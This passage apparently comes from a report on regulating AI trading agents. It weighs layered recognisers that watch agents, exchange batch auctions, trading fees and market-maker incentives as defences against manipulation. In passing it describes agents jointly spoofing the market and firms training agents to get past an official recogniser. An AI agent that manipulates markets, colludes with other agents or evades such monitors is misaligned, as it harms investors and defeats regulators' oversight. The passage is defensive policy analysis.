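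Where restraint does put a firm at a disadvantage, the best remedy is again a rule that binds every firm. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of recognisers for unwanted behaviour. Kurshan and colleagues propose controls at several levels. A recogniser beside each agent would guide or stop it within milliseconds. The firm would check the orders of all its agents together, to catch agents that jointly spoof the market even if none looks suspicious alone. Regulators would look for the same patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the controls.

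This design has not been tested, and a firm that knows the official recogniser can train its agent to get past it. Kurshan and colleagues recommend a variety of independently designed controls, partly so that one weakness doesn't defeat them all.

An exchange could make manipulation harder by collecting orders for a few seconds, keeping them hidden and then filling them all at a single price. Spoofers could not mislead anyone with hidden orders, but a genuine purchase could still raise the next price and attract trend chasers. A trading fee could also stop the agent in the worked example, as a wide spread would, but it would have to be 0.75 a share. An ordinary investor would then pay 75 to buy 100 shares, which is a lot when there may be no manipulator in the market.

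Payments can be more precise than fees. Exchanges already charge market makers less in return for quoting continuously, and Dwarakanath and colleagues suggest that exchanges and regulators consider incentives for market makers whose behaviour leads to more equal outcomes. An exchange that did this would also have to measure how much customers lose, or it could reward a market maker whose customers all do equally badly.
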